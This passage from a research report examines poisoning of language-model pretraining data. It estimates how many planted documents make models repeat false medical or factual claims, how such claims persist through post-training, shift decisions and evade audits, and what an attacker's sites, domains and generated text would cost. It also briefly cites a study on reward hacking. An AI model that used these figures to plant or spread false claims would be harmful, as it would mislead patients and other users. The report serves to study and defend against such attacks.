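Routine testing did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, including licensing exam questions. Tian and Rizoiu describe a similar result from Peng and colleagues (2025), who altered facts during continued training and found that scores on broad benchmarks changed little. An exam covers so many subjects that errors about a few of them hardly change the total. Small models may also have too little medical knowledge for poisoning to lower their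 scores much.

Alber's team did not test whether 2,000 articles would be enough in a larger corpus. They estimated that an attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles, which assumes that the share has to stay the same. The assumption makes a large difference:

| Training tokens | Articles needed if count matters | Articles needed if share matters |
|---|---|---|
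| 100 billion (tested) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 trillion (Llama 2) | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 5.9 trillion (Olmo 3) | 2,000 | 118,000 |

Neither column is an estimate for the tea article. The reviewers counted any harmful statement about vaccines, and the 2,000 articles made many different ones. An attacker who wants the model to repeat one particular statement could put it in every document, and so might need fewer documents. But the attacker would probably also want the statement to appear in most of the model's answers, and one extra harmful answer in 20 is far less than that.

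Share is clearly the right measure for one kind of damage, a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison share, and C and a are constants that are fitted to the results and change with model size and training time. Under standard smoothness assumptions, a would be 2, so cutting the poison share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers. The paper attributes this to rare examples that carry a lot of information, though for language models it offers this explanation as a hypothesis.

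General damage to the model shrinks towards zero as the planted share of the training data falls, whatever the exponent. A few hundred planted documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens would leave the model as capable as before, which suits an attacker who wants people to keep trusting the model.

### When true text competes

A trigger has no honest text to compete with, but a contested claim does. To see how much that matters, imagine an idealised model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that n documents in the corpus state that the tablet and the tea damage the liver, and m documents state that they are safe together. The idealised model repeats the false version with a frequency of

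s = n / (n + m)

With 90 false documents and 10 true ones, s is 90%. If the developer doubles the corpus and the number of true documents doubles with it, s falls to 82%. The attacker therefore has to keep up with the true text about this particular question, which may grow much faster or more slowly than the corpus as a whole. To reach a chosen value of s, they need

n = m × s / (1 − s)

This is reasoning from a simplified model. Real models generalise from related text, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

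Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied s directly. They continued the pretraining of finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as developers do when they update a model with new text. The new text consisted entirely of statements about 52 facts, written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and academic prose. Some statements were correct and others were plausible but false, such as the claim that the tiger, rather than the cheetah, is the fastest animal.

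| False share of the new text | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports over 55% for mixtures of 50% to 100%, but in the detailed results only mixtures of 90% and above reach that figure. When true and false statements were equally common, the models still gave the correct answer about as often as the false one, or more often. Most of the remaining answers were unclear or matched neither version.

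True text therefore protected the models considerably, and the percentages don't include the protection from facts the models had already learned in pretraining. The design also helped the attacker in ways the open web would not, because the false statements came at the end of training with no text on other subjects between them. The experiment shows how true and false text compete on one question, but not how many documents an attacker would need in a full corpus.

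Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after long periods without change, much as the backdoors appeared suddenly in the 250-document study. An attacker who plants slightly too few documents may therefore have almost no effect. Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although obscure facts might be expected to be easier to overturn. With only 52 facts, this result could depend on how plausible each false alternative was. For example, one false statement was that hockey players hit a ball, which is true of field hockey.

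To test very well-known facts, Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight models on text that included false statements about capital cities, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. With 500, two of the smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the smaller one's average margin in favour of the truth, on a logarithmic scale, had dropped from 18.4 to 0.15.

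A claim about a subject with fewer accurate documents took fewer passages to plant. The same team trained a model on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. After training on 100 short passages, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

These counts are similar to the 250 documents needed for a backdoor, but the false text was far more concentrated. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, about 11,000 times the planted documents' share of the training data for the largest model Souly's team trained. Nobody appears to have tested whether a hundred or a thousand passages would have the same effect when spread through trillions of tokens.

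Graf and colleagues planted claims at low shares during pretraining. The claims favoured one company or product over a rival, and plenty of honest text discusses both sides of such comparisons. Without planted text, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the favoured name 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of the data, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in planted text added only 6 to 9 percentage points.

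At a given share, the shift was roughly the same across model sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, before any post-training. If the larger models were trained on more text, their training data also contained more planted documents at each share, and the shift should have been bigger in them if only the count mattered. This is modest evidence that share matters for contested claims. The experiment fixed the shares but not the counts, so it wasn't designed to separate their effects.

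The original Dolma corpus contains an estimated 46,000 documents linking vaccines to autism and about 102,000 relevant ones that don't support the claim. An attacker would need to add roughly 875,000 documents to raise the false share to 90%, the level at which Churina's team saw most answers change. For the claim that chelation treats cancer, only about 3,100 relevant documents don't support it, so the attacker would need to add some 27,000.

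Both figures are rough, because a document that fails to support a claim doesn't necessarily contradict it, and because the 90% level comes from small models under unusual conditions. But they show that an adversary needs far fewer false documents when few existing ones contradict the claim. If only 50 pages state that the tea is safe with the tablet, 450 false ones would be enough to reach 90%.

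### Claims that nothing contradicts

For an uncontested claim, as for a trigger, m is zero, so the simplified model would repeat the claim every time, whatever the size of the corpus. This suggests that the number of false documents needed to plant an invented disease might not grow with the corpus, but the best available test only partly supports this.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted various texts, including biographies of invented people, into training data to study what models memorise. They first removed from the corpus any document that matched the inserted texts, so nothing competed with them. Each biography appeared between 1 and 256 times or, for comparison, not at all. The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same insertions in both cases.

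Of the two models, the one trained on the larger corpus retained less of the biographies at the same number of copies, and the same was true of nearly every other type of inserted text. The number of copies is therefore not the only factor, and a larger corpus can dilute a fact even when nothing contradicts it.

Forgetting is a likely reason. Sixteen copies spread evenly through 100 billion tokens come about 6 billion tokens apart, but in 500 billion tokens the gap is 31 billion. Tian and Rizoiu cite Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that facts injected during pretraining fade as training continues. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of a smaller model's training, the model had not retained them by the end. Texts inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread over the whole run.

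It is unclear why the backdoors didn't show the same dilution. One possibility is that every planted document in the backdoor study taught the same simple response, while each biography contained nine details. The measurements also differ, because Souly's team counted the backdoor as working once perplexity passed a threshold, which can hide a gradual weakening, while memorisation scores can reveal small losses. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise from fewer copies, so enlarging the model along with the corpus could offset some of the dilution. They tested only two corpus sizes, which is too few to show how fast the required number of copies rises.

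Accuracy also depends on how people ask the question. When the test supplied most of a biography and asked for a missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right almost every time after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the test gave only the person's name. An ordinary question about the tea is more like the harder test, because patients won't quote the planted article to the chatbot.

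Varied wording helps with this problem. Wei and colleagues trained another model on paraphrased biographies, and when the number of copies was high, it answered name-only questions better than the model trained on exact duplicates. An attacker would have to vary the wording anyway to keep the documents from being removed as duplicates. If the developer then repeats high-scoring pages, the attacker gets extra exposures without writing more documents, though exact repeats probably help less than new versions.

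No one has run this experiment with an invented disease like bixonimania, so the following conclusions are inferences from these results. The name is almost as distinctive as a trigger, so a model asked about the disease by name should draw on the planted text alone. A few hundred varied documents might then be enough to teach a large model what the disease is supposed to be. If a question only describes sore, discoloured eyelids, the model will also draw on everything it has learned about conjunctivitis and allergies. The invented disease then has to compete with those explanations, even though no document denies that it exists.

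The same reasoning makes it unlikely that models had learned bixonimania in pretraining by 2025. Five known documents presented it as real. Even if each had appeared on several other sites, the total would probably have been below 100, the number at which the simplest backdoor failed. This is further evidence that the chatbots found the disease by searching the web.

The tea article may fall between the two types. Even if the corpus contains nothing on the tea and the tablet together, the model has learned from thousands of pages about other foods and drugs. Most of those pages report no dangerous interaction, so the model may answer by default that this pair has none. That default could counteract the false claim as true text would, even though no page contradicts it. The effect might be weak, because false warnings about herbal remedies sound plausible and real interactions do occur. An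 experiment could test this by planting invented interactions and invented diseases and comparing how many documents each one takes.

For an uncontested claim, the backdoor study gives a provisional range for n of 250 to about 5,700 documents at the scale of Olmo 3. The lower figure assumes that only the number of documents matters. The upper figure assumes that only their share of the training data matters, so the attacker would have to match the 0.00016% that worked in the largest model, using documents of the same length. The results on memorisation suggest a figure in between, but the true number could also lie above the range, because it may be harder to teach a model a specific claim that has to surface in answers to loosely worded questions than to teach it to produce nonsense after a trigger.

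## Whether a planted claim lasts and affects decisions

A claim that a model learns in pretraining may weaken or disappear during post-training. Even a claim that survives may do little harm if the assistant repeats it when asked about it but doesn't use it when giving other advice.

### The first test of persistence

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison planted in pretraining lasts. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then made each model into an assistant with instruction tuning on helpful and safe replies, followed by preference training on the same material. They counted an effect as persistent if the assistant still differed measurably from one trained without poison. Every attack persisted except the one that planted a trigger for unlocking harmful answers.

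The belief-manipulation attack used 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. The team generated 50 questions for each comparison, planted 40 with answers and kept ten for testing. For each test question, they checked whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite.

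After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, on questions about both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter assistant answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both states to match.

However, the dose was very large. The 0.1% share was 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the team divided them evenly. Each comparison had only 40 short exchanges, so the model must have seen each exchange hundreds of times. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be 5.9 billion tokens. The team tried lower shares only for the gibberish trigger, so their result doesn't show that a false fact would last at a dose an outsider could realistically plant.

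### Smaller doses and larger models

Graf and colleagues tested lower doses. They pretrained models to favour one company or product over a rival, then tuned them on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the models' preference for the favoured name, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
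|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the 0.001% share, the largest model shifted 11.2 points towards the planted preference in pretraining, but only 2.3 points of that shift remained after instruction tuning. The three smallest models kept about 60% or more of their shift, while the two largest kept about a fifth or less. Each score averages only 60 test questions, so a remaining shift of two or three points could be due to chance.

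Planting more text barely increased the effect that remained after post-training. In the largest model, a hundred times as much planted text left a shift of 2.6 points instead of 2.3. If this also holds for bigger models, an attacker can't offset post-training by publishing more.

The format of the planted text mattered too. Both teams wrote most of it as labelled conversations between a user and an assistant, which resemble the examples used in post-training. When Graf's team removed the labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still shifted by 18.2 points in pretraining at the 0.1% share, but the shift disappeared after tuning. Even the unlabelled text was a question followed by an answer, so neither study tested an ordinary article like the one about the tea.

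Post-training may not protect commercial chatbots. Nobody knows whether retention keeps falling in models larger than those in the table, and Olmo 3 has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Zhang's team found planted beliefs in assistants of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size, though they used different post-training data. Backdoors can show the opposite trend. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a planted trigger survived clean post-training more strongly as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

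A brand preference may also be easier to remove than a false fact. Instruction tuning often teaches an assistant to treat competing products even-handedly, which would weaken a brand preference without changing what the assistant knows. An assistant's factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so post-training must leave most of it in place. GPT-4o mini endorsed retracted findings in Thelwall's test, which suggests that false information can also survive post-training, at least when many documents repeat it. A claim learned only weakly, from a few hundred documents, may be less durable.

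No published experiment seems to have followed a planted scientific claim from pretraining through full post-training in a model as large as Olmo 3. The newer studies either test backdoors or teach the false facts after pretraining.

### How firmly a model can hold a false fact

Slocum and colleagues took the second approach. They taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, a finished assistant with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they started with a detailed description of a world where it was true. A language model then wrote the 40,000 training documents set in that world, including papers, news articles and textbook passages, and revised them for consistency.

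The team tested whether the assistant would use a planted fact or only recite it. After teaching it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks didn't mention the false temperature, but believing it would change the answers. For most of the 24 facts tested, the assistant's work followed the planted version.

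They then challenged the assistant's answers. In one test, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Neither test changed most of the answers, and the assistant often defended them by citing details from the invented documents.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
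|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Held under challenge |
| Earlier event, reported differently | A well-known golfer turned down a move to a rival tour | Held under challenge |
| Plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held |
| Contradiction of elementary knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way |

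Training had less effect than the first row suggests, because the assistant already tended to favour those falsehoods. The team had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions sounded more likely. A planted claim can also affect some tasks but not others. The assistant used the false inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

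The team taught six falsehoods to Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and told it to think critically. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference either, and the model seldom changed its position partway through. Training also instilled the falsehoods at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, across a range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

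Slocum's team put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened models' belief in the most absurd facts but had little or no effect on their belief in the plausible ones. A web page that reproduces the tea article under a short warning might therefore still help to teach models the claim. The experiment didn't include pages that argue against a claim throughout, so its result may not apply to them.

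*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) taught a different model, Qwen3-14B, six false facts, including that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a programming textbook, and reproduced earlier results for five of them.

These experiments show that a plausible falsehood can work much like real knowledge once a model has learned it thoroughly. The models had no post-training afterward, so the experiments don't show whether the falsehood would survive it.

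*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) did add a later training stage, though it planted an attitude instead of a fact. Its documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. Reinforcement learning then trained the models to do it. The models' answers described reward hacking favourably, as the documents did, but learning to cheat still made the models behave badly in unrelated ways, which the documents were meant to prevent. The researchers concluded that such documents can steer later behaviour when they add a new association but do not easily override an old one. If the same applies to facts, an uncontested claim should be more likely to survive later training than a contested one.

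### When a false answer leads to a false decision

A patient may never ask whether the tea damages the liver, but may ask for a diet plan or for help with a list of medicines. The claim then matters only if it changes that advice. Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to study whether a planted claim affects tasks that don't ask about it directly. They tested the models they had taught false capitals, such as Berlin for France.

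The game works as follows:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one.
2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picks the city that best matches the seven answers. It can correct one wrong answer, because any two cities differ on four of the questions.

The rule never changes, so the model's answers determine the pick. The team compared each model with a copy trained on true statements in the same positions. For the direct test, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one.

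| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game (true training → false training) | True capital picked in game (true training → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
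| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Although the eight models favoured the false capital in nearly every direct test, false training raised their rate of false picks in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rule's error correction alone does not explain this gap, because the gap was already there in the individual answers. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 100% in the direct test.

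Most of Gemma's new errors were cities other than the planted one. Its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its choice of the planted city rose by only 10.3. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, together they can point to a third city. Similarly, an assistant that has partly absorbed the claim about the tea might give bad advice that doesn't mention liver damage.

Planted claims sometimes changed a model's decisions even when the model still preferred the true answer on the direct test. At the lower dose of 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 cases. Its pick moved from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards came from these 15 cases. In the next smallest model, such cases accounted for 12 of 18 boards. Two clean models of the smallest size differed from each other in this way on only three boards,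 and two of the next size on only one or two. The direct test missed this effect because it recorded only which answer was ahead, not how small the lead had become.

Whether a planted claim affects an answer can also depend on whether the model writes out intermediate steps. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned model for the currency used in France's capital. The model correctly named the euro when it gave only the answer, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote London and then pound sterling. Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they gave only the answer. Current assistants often write out intermediate steps before they reply, so planted claims could affect their answers more often. This is a guess, because the models tested were small and the false statements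 made up 21% to 35% of their training tokens.

### A story that outlasts its numbers

In the same team's bushfire experiment, the Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson. New South Wales police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. After the model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions.

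Ten of the twelve questions didn't mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 assertions. The rate was highest for requests for a public briefing, where seven of nine answers included the claim. Results varied considerably between training runs, from two assertions in twelve answers to eight in twelve.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. To find out which part of the passages caused the false answers, the researchers wrote new ones that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly led to no false assertions. For the tea article, this suggests that a model could stop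 reproducing the invented patient count and still link the tea to liver damage.

The model kept making wrong decisions even after it mostly stopped giving the planted number, 183. The researchers asked it how many people faced charges for lighting fires and applied two fixed cut-offs to its answers, 50 and 100, both well above the true figure. As training went on, replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The model had mostly replaced 183 with 133, which is also above both cut-offs. The false posts explain only some of the wrong decisions, since a model trained on neutral text also made 68.

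### What later correction repairs

In the capitals experiment, more training on ordinary text didn't remove the false claims. After 2,048 further training updates on geography statements that left out the affected countries, one set of poisoned models began their answers with the false capital in 146 of 165 cases, up from 121.

Graf's team, by contrast, found that instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference, even though the tuning data contained nothing on the subject. The capital-city models had received much heavier doses, and their later training used plain statements instead of conversations. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Claims may fade without deliberate correction if they were lightly planted, but probably not if the model learned them strongly.

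Training on the true facts worked better, with one serious exception. Tian and Rizoiu tried it on models that had seen false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to how contested claims appear on the web. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons but picked it in 82.7% of games, down from 88.8% before correction. Their preference for the truth was still much weaker than that of models that had never seen the falsehoods.

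The exception came when false statements had entirely replaced the true ones. Correction again restored the direct answers, to between 96.4% and 100%, but accuracy in the game fell from over 80% to 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a city at random. The models' yes-or-no answers had become little better than chance, though they rarely chose the false capital. Clean models that went through the same corrective training scored 88.4%, so the training alone didn't cause the drop.

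This result is striking, but it comes from only three runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the team tried correction on Llama and Gemma, the clean models also lost their ability to make decisions, so those tests can't isolate the poison's effect. They do suggest that correction lasts, because neither model returned to the false capitals during later training on other subjects.

Churina and colleagues instead used patching, which replaces some of a model's internal signals while it generates an answer. Patching reversed at most 56.8% of the effect.

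It may be easier to give the model the right information when it answers. When Tian and Rizoiu included the correct legal categories in their questions, the bushfire model no longer asserted arson arrests in any of its 12 answers, though three still gave a wrong number. Retrieval could have the same effect if it finds a reliable page about the tea. Like corrective training, this works only if someone has written down the truth. It can help even if the developer doesn't know about the planted claim.

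### Auditing a model by asking it

These experiments suggest that one direct question is a poor test for a planted claim, because the model's answer depends heavily on the wording. Tian and Rizoiu taught 12 false capitals to several models. When they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to name the city, it gave the false one in 11 cases. When they asked for a factual sentence instead, it was right all 12 times. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on the second request, giving 11 false answers compared with six on the first.

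Questions that take a falsehood for granted are especially likely to draw it out of a model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the open model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, wording the falsehood that matched each fact in five ways. The model made 18 errors when the wording presupposed the falsehood and between one and four with each of the other wordings. Nobody had planted these falsehoods, so an auditor who relies on leading questions will also flag models that merely go along with the user. The auditor could distinguish these from models with planted claims by asking a clean model the same questions.

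Auditors should also read what a model writes instead of comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, three models sometimes wrote the false capital even though they gave the true one a higher probability, but they never wrote the true capital when they gave the false one a higher probability. Zhang's and Graf's teams measured persistence by comparing probabilities, so their results may understate how often a poisoned assistant would state the planted claim.

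As in the experiment with false medical articles, a standard exam did not reveal the planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then preferred the wrong location in all 12 targeted tests. Only two of the exam's 14,042 questions are about the spleen's location, and the model got both right.

An auditor could test the tea claim better by asking the model about it in several wordings, requesting a leaflet or a medication review without mentioning the liver, and comparing the results with those of a model trained before the article appeared. This is practical for one suspected claim, but nobody could do it for every possible pairing of a drug and a food.

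Slocum's team found that models often named the planted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. But those models had just trained on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, which contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A few hundred soberly written articles among billions of others would probably not stand out in the same way.

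## What a whole attack would cost

An attacker pays for every false document they put online, including the ones that never reach the corpus. The basic calculation is

cost = (n / p) × (w + d) + F

where n is the number of planted documents the corpus must contain, p is the inclusion probability, w is the cost of writing one document, d is the cost of placing it, and F is the total of the fixed costs, such as domain names and accounts.

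| Term | Available figures | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| n, documents needed | 2,000 articles in a corpus of 100 billion tokens | One experiment on small models; anything for larger corpora is extrapolation |
| p, inclusion probability | 0.13% for comments, about 18% for an English page on the attacker's own site | A simulation for comments and a rough calculation for pages; neither includes the chance that a crawler copies the page |
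| w, writing | $0.0025 per article in the experiment, about $0.00025 now | Good, because companies publish their prices |
| d, placing | Almost nothing for one more page on an existing site, unknown for a comment | Mostly guesswork |
| F, fixed costs | Perhaps $15 a year per domain, plus hosting and labour | A typical price for domains, guesswork for the rest |

### Two cases for a large corpus

An attacker might target a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The closest experiment with a stated cost used false vaccine articles, and a dose of 0.001% took 2,000 articles and $5. According to Tangermann, the researchers generated 150,000 medical articles in all within 24 hours, so the writing would not take an attacker much time either.

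If only the number of articles matters, the attacker still needs 2,000. If the share matters, the attacker needs 0.001% of the larger corpus, which is 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles costing $750. These figures assume that every article gets into the training data. The next table instead uses the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, and assumes that the attacker words each article differently so that developers don't remove it as a duplicate.

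| | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| False articles needed in the corpus | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost of writing that many | $5 | $750 |
| Attempts needed at 0.13% | 1.5 million | 230 million |
| Cost of writing an article for every attempt | $3,800 | $580,000 |

Writing the text alone would then cost far more than the published $5, and these totals don't include the cost of placing it. The attacker would also get little for the money, since the original dose added only about one harmful answer in every 20.

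### Why 0.13% is a poor guide to whole articles

Most of the 1.5 million "attempts" are pages without comments, where the attacker would post nothing. On pages with comments, the rate is about 4%, so the attacker would need about 50,000 comments in the first case and 7.5 million in the second.

But a comment can't replace an article, because the simulated comments were only about 50 tokens long, a tenth of the length of the vaccine articles. If the share of tokens matters, the attacker would have to post about 75 million comments to get the necessary 3 million into the corpus. That is slightly more than the estimated number of pages with comments in the whole December 2025 crawl, so the attacker could not deliver the larger dose through comments at any price.

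An attacker with their own website has much better odds, because they can always post and they choose the language. About 18% of the unique English pages that the crawler copies would be kept, according to the earlier estimate. That is nearly 140 times the rate for comments, though a developer with much stricter filters might keep only about 1%. The attacker's success therefore also depends on how many pages the crawler will take from one site.

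### Current prices

Generating text costs less than it did when the researchers produced the vaccine articles at $5 per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists that model's price as $1.20 per million output tokens, and OpenAI halves the price for work submitted in batches. The newer GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million on OpenAI's standard price list. At that rate, 2,000 articles of 500 tokens cost 50 cents and 300,000 cost $75. Instructions to the model add a little to the cost, and a model that reasons before it writes will use more tokens.

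A new domain name with a common ending typically costs $10 to $20 a year. Prices for expired names vary much more, because buyers may have to bid for one that still attracts visitors.

Preprints.org, which hosted the bixonimania papers, posts preprints for free, so the main limit there is screening. If 35% of posted PDFs reach the corpus, as estimated earlier, an attacker who wanted 2,000 papers in it would have to post about 5,700. Even lax screeners would probably notice thousands of papers about the same tablet and tea. Journal publication is too expensive to use in bulk. A paper mill might charge roughly $3,000 for a whole paper, so 100 papers would cost $300,000.

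### Articles on the attacker's own sites

Common Crawl's May 2026 crawl averaged 52 pages per host. Suppose that the crawler copies 52 pages from each of the attacker's sites, that 18% of these survive filtering, and that each site needs its own domain at $15 a year.

| | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the crawler must copy | 11,000 | 1.7 million |
| Cost of writing them with GPT-6 Luna | $3 | $420 |
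| Sites needed | 210 | 32,000 |
| Cost of the domains for a year | $3,200 | $480,000 |

Placement costs more than a thousand times as much as writing in both cases. Even with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the same price table, writing would cost less than a tenth as much as the domains. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, a hundred times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

The number of pages per site is the weakest assumption. It is an average, but sites vary hugely, and Common Crawl takes more pages from domains that are better connected to the rest of the web. The domains in the smaller case would cost about $170 if the crawler took 1,000 pages from each site, and about $33,000 if it took five. Repeated crawls could also pick up different pages over a year, which would reduce the number of sites needed. But the table leaves out hosting and labour. An hour of work on each of 210 sites,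 at $20 an hour, would cost more than their domains.

An uncontested claim, such as an invented disease, might take fewer documents. The earlier estimate, extrapolated from Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoors, was 250 to 5,700 documents at Olmo 3's scale. The upper end rises to about 14,400 in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Under the same assumptions about sites, the domains would cost about $400 for 250 documents and $23,000 for 14,400.

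A private individual could therefore afford the attack if a fixed number of documents is enough. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, the poorly funded outsider considered so far could not afford it, but a large company or a government could.

### What falling AI prices change

The price of AI has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches the score, and after two years it slows to 4.7-fold a year. Models have been able to write a passable false article for more than two years, so the slower rate is probably more relevant.

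*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in price at 5- to 10-fold and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds much smaller declines in 21,024 posted prices. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year, and prices adjusted for quality fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens.

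Individual prices can also change abruptly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% on 30 July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Before the cut, a million output tokens cost about $6, slightly more than the researchers had paid for their vaccine articles.

None of this changes the total much, because making the text free would save the attacker only $3 out of about $3,200 in the smaller case. Better models could still lower the total if they reduced the labour of running convincing websites, which is a larger expense and harder to estimate.

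### Waiting, failure and exposure

The attacker also has to wait for the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna about five months after its knowledge cutoff of 16 February 2026. An article posted in January 2026 would have taken at least six months to affect users, and one posted in March would have been too late for the model's training data. For Olmo 3, the gap between cutoff and release was about 11 months.

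This delay makes it hard to learn from mistakes. An attacker who publishes too few articles, or writes them in a style that the filters reject, may not find out until the next model appears. Even then, they can't tell whether the crawler missed the pages, the filters removed them or post-training weakened the claim.

The cost formula also makes success look more predictable than it is, because an attacker's pages are not accepted or rejected independently. If they were, and each of 11,000 pages had an 18% chance of inclusion, between about 1,900 and 2,100 would nearly always get in. But a filter that rejects one site because of its layout may reject all the others built from the same template. The attacker could then pay the full price and get almost nothing into the corpus.

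Getting the documents in is also only part of the task. If q is the chance that the whole attack works, the average cost per success is

cost per success = cost / q

With a 10% chance of success, the $3,200 attack costs $32,000 per success on average. Nobody has measured this chance, q, for a scientific claim. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, only about a fifth of a lightly planted preference remained after instruction tuning, which suggests that an attacker shouldn't assume q is high. But many developers use Common Crawl, so the same pages could enter several companies' models at no extra cost.

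Exposure can make the attack more expensive. If two hundred websites all warn about the same unknown interaction, a pharmacist or journalist could discover the pattern with an ordinary search. News reports and corrections would then enter later corpora, and the attacker would need more false documents to sustain the claim once it was contested. Deleting the sites wouldn't hide the attempt, since anyone can search Common Crawl's archive for the pages it copied.

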